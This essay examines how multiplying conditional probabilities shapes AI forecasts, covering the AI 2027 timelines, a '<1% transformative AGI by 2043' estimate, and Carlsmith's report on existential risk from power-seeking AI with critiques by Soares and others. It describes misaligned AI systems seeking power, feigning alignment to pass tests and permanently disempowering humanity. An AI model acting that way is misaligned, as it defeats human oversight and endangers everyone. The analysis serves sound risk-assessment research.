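The AI 2027 story makes many specific predictions, so its pace can be compared with actual progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

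The story describes a faster path than Lifland's median. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication, while the median in his benchmarks-and-gaps results was 44 months. Progress that matched that median would have moved at about 52% of the story's pace. By this measure, actual progress has been faster than the sum of the gaps implied, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that adding them up gave too early a date. The comparison is rough, because the grades cover things like revenue and benchmark scores, not the gaps themselves.

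The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, also suggests that progress is ahead of the story. It starts from a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it did historically. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a pace the story doesn't reach until five months later. Lifland's original handmade path doesn't reach it until about September 2027.

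The November update reports that all its authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Once such an AI exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so coding would be automated by then or earlier.

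If they are right, the original sum was probably too long, and Lifland's adjustment from 2028 to 2030 made his forecast worse. Part of the difference arises because the forecasts since August assume progress as fast as is technically possible, while the 2030 figure allowed for political and economic delays. The forecasters published the November update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors. Their medians have moved later and then earlier again within 20 months, mostly because their views changed about how much AI speeds up its own development.

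## Multiplying the steps to an AI milestone: the "less than 1% by 2043" forecast

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) came out two years before the AI 2027 story and estimates the odds of a more demanding milestone. It lists ten things that have to happen first, gives each a conditional probability, and multiplies them to get 0.4%, or about 1 in 250. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with several high finishes in forecasting tournaments.

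Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the forecast for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and took their definition of *transformative AGI* from its rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as broadly capable as a person. Transformative AGI must also be quick and affordable to train for nearly every valuable task, including physical jobs, and must do the work for no more than a person would cost, which they set at $25 an hour. An AI that outperformed every expert but cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't count, nor would one that did all the world's office work but couldn't do plumbing. They think AGI without these extra conditions is much more likely by 2043.

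| Step | Probability, given the other steps so far | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
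| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest figure, 16%, is for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ basic arithmetic operations per second. They think an early AGI might need anything from a ten-thousandth of that to ten thousand times as much.

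The 40% for learning reflects how hard it is to practise some jobs in simulation. A computer can learn the board game Go quickly because it can simulate the board perfectly and score each game immediately, but a company developing self-driving cars has to send out fleets of cars and pay people to supervise them. Sanders struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. An AGI invented in 2038 would also have only four or five years to learn nearly every job.

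Sanders pointed out that many people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hired them to do it. This suggests that robots' bodies weren't good enough in 2023, regardless of what controlled them.

### Their answer to the multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection themselves. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think they have neither missed parallel paths nor failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps.

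They say their steps are generic enough to cover parallel paths. The first, for example, allows any kind of algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption is that the AI will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories.

They also say that many of their conditional probabilities differ a lot from their unconditional ones. Their 46% for chips and power would be much lower if they didn't assume that the world was on track for transformative AGI. The same assumption lowered their probabilities for other steps, because they think such a world has a higher risk of disruptive regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

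So they did account for the condition, but they may still have conditioned too little, as Kaufman may have in his cryonics estimate. A step can also have an accurate conditional probability without being necessary.

### Steps that can make up for each other

In the discussion under the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, commenters debated at length whether the steps are separate requirements at all. One argued that algorithms and computing power mostly trade off, since a better algorithm needs less computing power and more computing power can make up for a worse algorithm. That makes it hard to say what a 60% chance of "having the algorithms" means.

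The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. If each has a 50% chance of being above its own average, multiplying those chances gives 1 in 32. The right answer is 50% if the quantities are normally distributed, because a large surplus in one can offset shortfalls in the others.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, but this doesn't answer the objection. If the five quantities are independent, each conditional probability is 50%, and 1 in 32 is the correct chance that *all five* are above average. However, the sum can be above average even when some of the five are not.

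How much this matters depends on the step. Algorithms, learning speed, running costs and chip production all affect how much work AI can do for a given amount of money, so progress in one can make up for slow progress in another. Robots are harder to replace, although the commenter thought a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for some trade-offs by averaging over a wide range of computing requirements. The commenter acknowledged this and withdrew part of the criticism.

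Some of the steps also rest on the same evidence. The first two both draw on the general record of AI taking longer than expected. Sanders cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that AI would learn quickly, and the commenter asked how that slow progress could be evidence of several separate difficulties. If the cars lacked good enough algorithms, that alone would explain their slow progress, which would then be weak evidence about how fast an AI with good algorithms could learn.

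Self-driving cars also cast doubt on the 16% for running costs. If driving takes 1% of a brain, the brain estimate implies that driving needs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. The commenter put the cars' computers at about 10¹⁴, ten thousand times less. One of the two forecasters called this an "excellent argument" but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars of 2023 were still much worse than people at handling crowded car parks, unusual signs and unmapped routes. That is a fair reply about driving in 2023, but it leaves the brain estimate with little support from tasks computers could already do.

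### Delays that count as failures

A war could delay transformative AGI without making it impossible. Sanders explained that the 70% is the chance that no war delays it past 2043, not the chance of peace. The main worry was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of TSMC, which by their account made all advanced AI chips in 2023. Losing TSMC would cause a delay of several years while chip designers adapted their products for other factories and manufacturers built new ones.

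These probabilities therefore depend on how much time there is to spare. Suppose a war causes a three-year delay. If transformative AGI would otherwise have arrived at a random time in the five years before the deadline, the delay pushes it past 2043 in 60% of cases. If it would have arrived at a random time in the 15 years before the deadline, the figure is 20%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect any success to come close to the deadline because they consider the technical steps so hard. Their figures are consistent with that expectation. But someone who raises the technical probabilities should also expect success to come earlier, and should therefore raise the last five probabilities.

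Another commenter identified two steps that didn't seem fully conditional. If the world has already expanded chip production massively, Taiwan should matter much less than it did in 2023. Strict regulation would probably slow algorithms and hardware too, so it is less likely in a world where both are on schedule. The reply called the first point "a great criticism" and accepted that today's distribution of chip factories might have influenced the estimate too much.

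The same commenter objected that events that slow AI down get their own steps, while events that speed it up don't. No probability can exceed 100%, so good news can't have a row of its own in the table. The commenter suggested three possible "rerailments":

- an international race to build AGI
- an expensive superintelligent AI that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs
- an economic boom that pours money into the technology

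If each of these scenarios has a 5% chance of letting a world meet the deadline it would otherwise have missed, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hadn't given these scenarios explicit probabilities, and in their reply they called it "very reasonable" to do so.

Even on its own assumptions, though, the 14% is too high, because it leaves out the risk that war, regulation or another derailment stops a rescued world. Giving those worlds the same 38% chance of avoiding every derailment lowers the total to just under 6%. The commenter also accepted that a rescue is harder than a derailment, since a world that misses the deadline may miss it by decades. But the original ten steps contribute only 0.4%, so even three 1% chances of a rescue would contribute more.

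### Which steps carry the result

The table shows what happens to the total when the disputed probabilities change and everything else stays the same.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Depression: 95% to 99% | 0.42% |
| War and regulation: 70% to 90% each | 0.66% |
| Learning: 40% to 80% | 0.80% |
| All five derailments: no chance of happening | 1.1% |
| Running costs: 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
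| Learning to 80% and running costs to 50% | 2.5% |
| The same, with algorithms at 90% | 3.7% |
| The same, with no derailments either | 9.9% |

The first change comes from a commenter who thought that about one in ten financial crises would derail transformative AGI, while the forecast seemed to assume one in two. Settling that disagreement would make almost no difference to the total, but the dispute over the brain matters more. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%, which brings the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

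Ruling out any single derailment would not raise the total above 1%, but a large enough increase in the probability of the running-cost step would. Reaching 10% would take large increases in several steps. The current total is the same as if each of the ten steps had a probability of 58%. That figure would have to be 79% for a total of 10%, and 93% for a total of 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that reaching 10% requires probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". But 79% per step seems much less unreasonable if the same fast progress would make most of the steps succeed together.

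Changing one row at a time hides this possibility. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the critics are right about the pace of AI, in which case each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance. If the original figures hold in the other 90% of cases and the derailment figures stay the same throughout, the total is 2.6%, more than six times the published figure. Most of that total comes from the 10% chance that the critics are right. A forecast this low therefore depends heavily on how sure the forecaster is of the view of AI progress behind all the steps.

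Some critics objected to the question being forecast. One commenter argued that the contest was really about the danger from advanced AI, and that an expensive superhuman AI without robots could be dangerous enough. Removing the steps for running costs and robots raises the total to about 4%, and removing chips and power as well raises it to 9%. AI that does nearly all human work at human-level cost requires those steps, even if they may be irrelevant to the danger. Another commenter noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, already wrote text for far less than $25 an hour, but this meets the cost requirement for only one kind of work.

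### Evidence since 2023

The outcome in 2043 is still unknown, so the only evidence so far is about individual steps.

Sanders thought the biggest disagreement with the critics was over how fast AI would improve itself. He agreed that if it improved itself quickly, the forecast's conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent. In another exchange, the forecasters' side argued that even a fourfold increase in researchers' productivity might not be "all that path-breaking", because a shortage of computing power would hold the research back. Under their assumption that research depends equally on labour and capital, a fourfold increase in labour productivity doubles output (√4 = 2).

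That is about the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, but a doubling this early would have 17 years to affect progress before 2043. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are also right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the 60% for the algorithms and the figures for learning and running costs were probably all too low.

The forecast gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053. If everything moved at twice the expected pace from the end of 2026, progress by 2043 would match what was originally expected by 2060, which would put the probability between 3% and 41%. This calculation is too generous because the forecast already assumed some acceleration, and faster AI research doesn't automatically speed up the building of chip factories, power plants and robots.

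Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's side of the discussion set out in advance how self-driving cars in 2030 would count as evidence about early AGI. Robotaxis that still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations would count against it. Robotaxis in wide use across the United States, with few elsewhere and few privately owned self-driving cars, wouldn't count either way. Superhuman driving by many measures would count in favour, and cars that could quickly learn the signs and rules of new countries would be strong evidence for it. Because these tests concern driving in 2030, they can't settle much in 2026, but they make it harder to reinterpret the results later.

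### Adding a step and adding a task

An eleventh step with a 90% chance would lower the forecast from 0.40% to 0.36%. In the AI 2027 model, which adds up gaps, an extra gap would move the date later. With either method, a forecaster who searches carefully for obstacles and lists each one will expect AI later. Adding an obstacle corrects the forecast if the obstacle is real and separate from the others, but distorts it if progress elsewhere would have removed the obstacle anyway.

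The two methods differ more in how they handle faster research. In the AI 2027 model, faster research shortens all the remaining gaps at once, whereas a forecaster using a table of ten probabilities has to work out separately how it changes each one.

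## Multiplying the premises of an AI catastrophe

The 2043 forecast multiplied the probabilities of the steps AI would have to pass before it could do nearly all human work. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had already used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate how likely AI is to permanently take power away from people. He gave about a 5% chance that this would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's long-term future could be.

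The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Here, an AI is *misaligned* if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

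| Premise | Probability, given the premises before it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power once in use, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
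| 5. The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the product most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power. But a company only needs an AI that won't seek power in the situations the AI actually encounters, and he thinks testing would reveal many problems in advance. A misaligned AI could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, though he considers this a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be looking for. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people could suffer that much damage and still regain control.

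Premise 4 gets a higher figure partly because of the premises before it. If there are strong reasons to build these systems, and the misaligned ones look attractive, somebody will probably use one. Carlsmith writes that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises this probability "a lot", so he was at least trying to condition on them.

### Carlsmith's doubts about his own figure

Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Kaufman, and warns that his own estimate could suffer from all three errors Yudkowsky describes: updating too little on earlier premises, avoiding high probabilities and overlooking alternative routes. He adds that a shorter argument isn't necessarily more reliable, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

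He regards 5% as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But if one of the six probabilities is too high, the true risk could be below 5%.

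He also has doubts unrelated to multiplication. The whole story seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and in his experience such visions of the future are usually wrong. He points out that most of the people he discusses AI with are unusually worried about it. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using a low or a high figure for every premise gave a range of 1% to 40%.

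To check whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith restated the argument with three:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%)
- aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%)
- misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%)

The product is 4.6%, slightly below the six-premise figure. If the number of premises had driven Carlsmith's answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher figure. It should have been at least a little higher anyway, because the shorter version no longer requires strong incentives. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

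In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, but small increases are enough to double their product. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%, brings the product to 10%.

Events since then could have much the same effect. If the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the probability of premise 1 is much higher than 65%. Companies are also openly trying to build AI that can plan and act independently, which supports premise 2. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives a product of 9.9%.

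### Soares's objection

Nate Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praises the report as clear and well reasoned but calls 5% much too low.

Part of Soares's criticism is that someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give each one about 50%, and so end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the argument is about. That gives about 1 in 64 (1.6%) for six steps and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for three. Soares found it striking that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is close to their geometric mean, 4.4%. He worried that Carlsmith's probabilities mostly reflected the multiple-stage fallacy.

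The closeness to 4.4% isn't good evidence of that. A forecaster drawn towards 50% at every step would get about 1.6% from the long version and 12.5% from the short one, but Carlsmith got about 5% from both. The geometric mean of his premises is 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one, so his figures fell when each premise had to cover more.

Soares's own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that six premises would give him a lower number, and when he checked, his quick figures of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiplied to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. He thought the true risk was higher than either figure, because his conditional probabilities would probably rise on reflection and because catastrophes could happen without all the premises being true.

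So doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by about a tenth and didn't lower Carlsmith's. That effect is much smaller than the gap between 5% and 69%.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Comparing the two sets of six figures shows which premises account for the disagreement. The ratios for the six premises multiply to give the ratio between the final estimates, so the last column gives each premise's share of the total gap on a logarithmic scale.

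| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 10% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.3 | 9% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 90% | 2.3 | 31% |
| 4. Serious failures | 65% | 95% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 33% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.1 | 2% |

Using Soares's figures for premises 3 and 5 alone raises Carlsmith's 5% to 27%, which closes about two thirds of the gap. Premise 2 matters much less, although it has attracted some of the harshest criticism. Yudkowsky later mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts as an agent. He accepted a correction that the 80% was for a narrower claim, that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems. Raising the 80% to 100% would only increase the total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

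There is also a limit to how much a failure to condition could explain. Suppose Carlsmith had ignored the conditions completely, so that his six figures were the probabilities of each premise on its own. However closely the premises were linked, the chance that all six are true couldn't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 40%. Allowing for correlation is therefore not enough to get from Carlsmith's figures to 69%. At least some of the figures have to change, or most of the risk has to come from routes outside the argument.

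In an online discussion of the report, Carlsmith had doubted that people who strongly disagreed with his conclusion would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to the method. Soares fits that expectation, since he used the same premises and still reached 69%. Rohin Shah, who assigned probabilities to the premises for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's figures, ended up close to Carlsmith. He got 3%, then thought 4% was more accurate.

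### What they disagree about

On premise 3, Soares doubts that researchers will have enough time. He thinks that making an AI reliably defer to people would require a mastery of its inner workings that nobody is close to having. Most of the survival probability in his estimate comes from the chance that advanced AI arrives later than he expects. Carlsmith replied that he expects researchers to have years to work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to be informative. He also gave some weight to the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy and AI systems "just do what you train them to do".

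On premise 5, Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He argues that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a project that 14-year-olds could finish in the same number of hours, and that AI might pass from one level to the other in a weekend. In that case there may be no serious warning before the final failure.

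Soares also doubted that people would make good use of a warning. The coronavirus pandemic did about $10 trillion of damage, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, this could lead to international bans. Soares agreed that such a disaster might have that effect, but considered it unlikely that an AI would be capable of that much harm and no more.

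This disagreement about AI is also about the probability of premise 5 given premise 4. If Soares is right about the narrow range of abilities, an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably do far worse, so that probability should be very high. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 for this reason. A probability of 60% would raise his total to 7.7%, and Soares's 95% would raise it to 12%.

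### Arguments that really need several steps

Carlsmith doesn't think an argument is suspect just because it has many steps. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The prediction requires several unlikely things to happen, so multiplying their probabilities is the right approach. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument to show how many separate conditions it has, without adding more.

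By that standard, he considers three premises close to the minimum for the case about AI: the systems arrive, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons. He also doubts that the six premises miss most of the ways AI could take power. If at least half of the risk comes from scenarios in which all six are true, the total can't be more than about 10% on his figures.

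He suggests handling correlation by making the shared cause a separate premise. For example, a forecast of Trump's nomination could start with the chance that Trump is a really effective campaigner. For AI, the possible shared causes Carlsmith listed were a very fast increase in AI's abilities, a generally incompetent response from society, and the possibility that "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general".

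For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI's abilities increase very fast. In that case premises 3 and 5 each have an 80% chance, and otherwise each has about 23%. Either premise then has a 40% chance overall, as in Carlsmith's table, but the chance of both is

0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.23² ≈ 0.23

Multiplying 40% by 40% gives only 16%. If Carlsmith had overlooked a shared cause this strong, accounting for it would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. More than four fifths of the risk would then come from the scenario in which AI improves very fast, so a reader would know to investigate that scenario next.

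The third candidate can make a bigger difference. Soares made the same point as AronT, that early successes are evidence for whoever predicted them. Suppose Carlsmith gives Soares's figures a 10% chance of being right and keeps his own for the other 90%. By the time the first four premises have come true, the chance that Soares is right should have risen to 37%. The probability of premise 5 should then be 61% instead of 40%. The total is

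0.1 × 69% + 0.9 × 5.1% ≈ 11.5%

and most of it comes from the 10% chance that Soares is right. It isn't clear that Carlsmith should make this correction in full, because his 40% for premise 3 may already include some allowance for the pessimists' view. He did mention a similar argument with only two steps: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, and that the people at MIRI are right about what happens next. Its answer depends almost entirely on how much someone trusts MIRI.

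### What the reviewers' figures show

Twelve people, including Soares, reviewed the report and answered questions about its premises. AronT looked for shared causes by converting their probabilities to log odds and correlating their answers across premises. The correlations were mostly positive. The table lists the nine reviewers who answered all six questions separately and clearly.

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 5 | Product of all six | Reviewer's overall estimate |
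|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 80% | 90% | 2.3% | 2% |

Reviewers who expected alignment to be hard also tended to expect a serious failure to end in a takeover. AronT suggests that a belief in sudden jumps affects both answers, because such jumps would make alignment harder and leave less time to respond. The correlation between answers to premises 3 and 5 is 0.91 when a tenth reviewer, who skipped only the last premise, is included. Without the philosopher David Thorstad, whose answers were extremely low, it is still 0.68. AronT says this data deserves almost no trust, which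 seems fair with so few reviewers.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that anyone had failed to condition. Suppose one reviewer answers 80% to two questions and another answers 20% to both. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but each may have answered the second question assuming that the first premise is true. Conversely, if every reviewer forgot to condition but their answers on different premises varied independently, the correlation would be zero even though every product was wrong. AronT's calculation shows that the same beliefs influence several answers, which makes a failure to condition more dangerous but doesn't show that one occurred.

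The correlation does matter to anyone who combines the reviewers' answers. Averaging the nine reviewers' figures for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's figures first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much. The first method mixes the pessimists' answers on one premise with the optimists' answers on the next, so its result doesn't reflect that some reviewers consider nearly every premise likely.

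Most reviewers evidently just reported the product as their overall estimate, so comparing the last two columns doesn't test whether products are lower than whole estimates. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. His overall estimate of 65% is 1.5 times his product.

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, the same questions. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median overall estimate was 1%, five times as high. Some of them may have corrected for the fallacy, since the survey included a direct question about it. But the gap could also arise without any correction, because multiplying each person's answers and taking the median of the results can give a different number from multiplying the median answers.

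The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. They gave premise 5 a probability of 5%, an eighth of his figure. A general reluctance to give probabilities far from 50% can't explain that answer.

### Survival as a list of requirements

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in positive terms, to see whether the gloomy wording affected his answers. In that version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%), if alignment isn't much harder (65%), or if misaligned systems don't cause a catastrophe (80%). Together these give humanity about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that this doesn't test for the fallacy, because any one of the three is enough for survival. Answers near 50% push the total towards 7 in 8 with three such conditions and 63 in 64 with six.

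He proposed also listing things that survival *requires*. His example has three:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy
- researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently

Someone trying to sound moderate might answer 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. He used them to argue that equally cautious-sounding answers can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the forecaster divides into steps.

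Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three things. People might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might manage it. If there is a 20% chance of survival whenever something on the list is missing, the total becomes

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38

Carlsmith's first premise leads to a similar figure. He gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the dangerous systems by 2070, in which case alignment doesn't need to be solved by then. On his figures, the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 35%, however badly alignment research goes.

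In a fictional dialogue, a pessimist says that two dozen things might change when AI becomes too powerful for people to correct. Even if researchers foresee three quarters of them, the pessimist says, some of the solutions will fail on the first attempt. A doubter turns the charge of fallacy on the pessimist, asking whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. If people have a 95% chance of handling each of the 24 changes successfully, their chance of handling them all is only 29%. A 90% chance overall would require 99.6% for each change, which sounds overconfident.

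The doubter draws a comparison with programs that generate pictures. The same general method of learning solved many of the problems these programs faced, including hands, birds, composition and colour. Someone who had listed those problems in advance and treated them as independent could have wrongly concluded that such a program would never work. The safety of AI could have a similar shared cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that good behaviour carries over well to new situations, in which case each of 24 changes is 99.5% safe, and otherwise each is 90% safe. Raising the average, 94.75%, to the 24th power gives a 27% chance that everything goes well. The correct figure is 48%, which comes from calculating the chance for all 24 changes in each case and then averaging the two results.

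In the dialogue, the pessimist calls this a stupid question and gives no answer. The pessimist could have replied that the picture programs had many chances to fail. Early ones drew hands badly, and their developers could try again. A pessimist who thinks the first serious failure of a powerful AI will be the last can accept the correlation and still expect a worse result, because even 48% is a terrible chance of survival.

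A comment on the dialogue suggests looking at whether a team has a record of preventing problems or only of fixing them afterward. A team that keeps noticing problems only after they occur will probably miss the next one too, even if it fixed all the earlier ones. There is more reason to trust a team when the stakes are higher if it has repeatedly prevented problems. That record would help either side estimate the later conditional probabilities it multiplies.

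### Five ways to avoid disaster

The same dispute came up again when Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The review lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe. The table uses the wording that Bentham's Bulldog and Harms, who also works at MIRI, agreed on.

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Probability, if nothing before it has | Remaining risk |
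|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice the danger, shut the AI down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog called a 2.6% risk of this kind insane, and urged people to work on reducing it.

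Harms checked whether the figures were conditional by examining the reasons behind each one, which is more informative than objecting to the number of stages. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet the reasons for optimism there include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, the training method that the second stage relies on. If that method has already failed in the second stage, it can't be a reason for optimism in the third. Harms suggests merging the two stages and giving the combined stage a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, because two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%. But if removing the repeated reasons lowered the third stage's chance of success from 70% to 40%, the final risk would double to 5.2%.

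He objects to the fourth stage by dividing it into five requirements. The AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep a ban in place. Quoting a remark from the review, he points out that if five steps each have an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only about a third of the time. Replacing 60% with 33% raises the final risk to 4.3%, and combining this with the previous correction raises it to 8.7%.

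This is the method that Harms criticizes, used in the other direction, and it has the same weakness because the five requirements aren't independent. The more frightening the incident, the more likely people are to notice it and unite. Soares had recommended this kind of exercise as a check, and it works well as one because it shows that 60% needs a defence. It doesn't establish that the right figure is 33%.

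Alternative routes matter more here than they do in Carlsmith's argument. Harms notes that the review gives a separate 8% chance to disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't include that chance in the 2.6%, so anyone who quotes 2.6% as the total risk from AI leaves out about three quarters of that risk.

The two were also partly answering different questions. The book claims that everyone will die *if* someone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, so a global ban that prevents this isn't evidence against the claim. Removing the first and fourth stages, which both include the possibility of a ban, gives a risk of 7.2%. Harms would replace all five stages with two: people might not build it, and it might be fine if they do. That would make double counting harder, but it would also bring back the problem Carlsmith warned about, since "it might be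 fine" covers several hopes that readers would want to judge separately.

### Premises without conditions

Carlsmith later cut his report to less than half its length for a book, as he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes the argument from a version dated 2025, which has the same six premises. Thorstad states them as plain claims, whereas Carlsmith made each one conditional on those before it.

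This is harmless in Thorstad's paper, which doesn't multiply anything. He asks whether the reasons for particular premises are good enough, and a plain list makes that easier to follow. But putting probabilities on the plain claims and multiplying them would be a serious mistake. Misaligned systems can't do a trillion dollars of damage unless somebody can build them, so the plain probability of premise 4 already includes the doubt about premise 1. On Carlsmith's figures, the plain probabilities of the first five premises are roughly the running products in his table: 65%, 52%, 21%, 14% and 5.4%. Multiplying these together with the 95% for the last premise gives about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 20.

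Thorstad mainly disputes *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that most intelligent agents will seek it. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this is enough to support the argument for catastrophe. That argument requires AI systems that want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that the leading arguments don't establish the stronger claim about AI systems.

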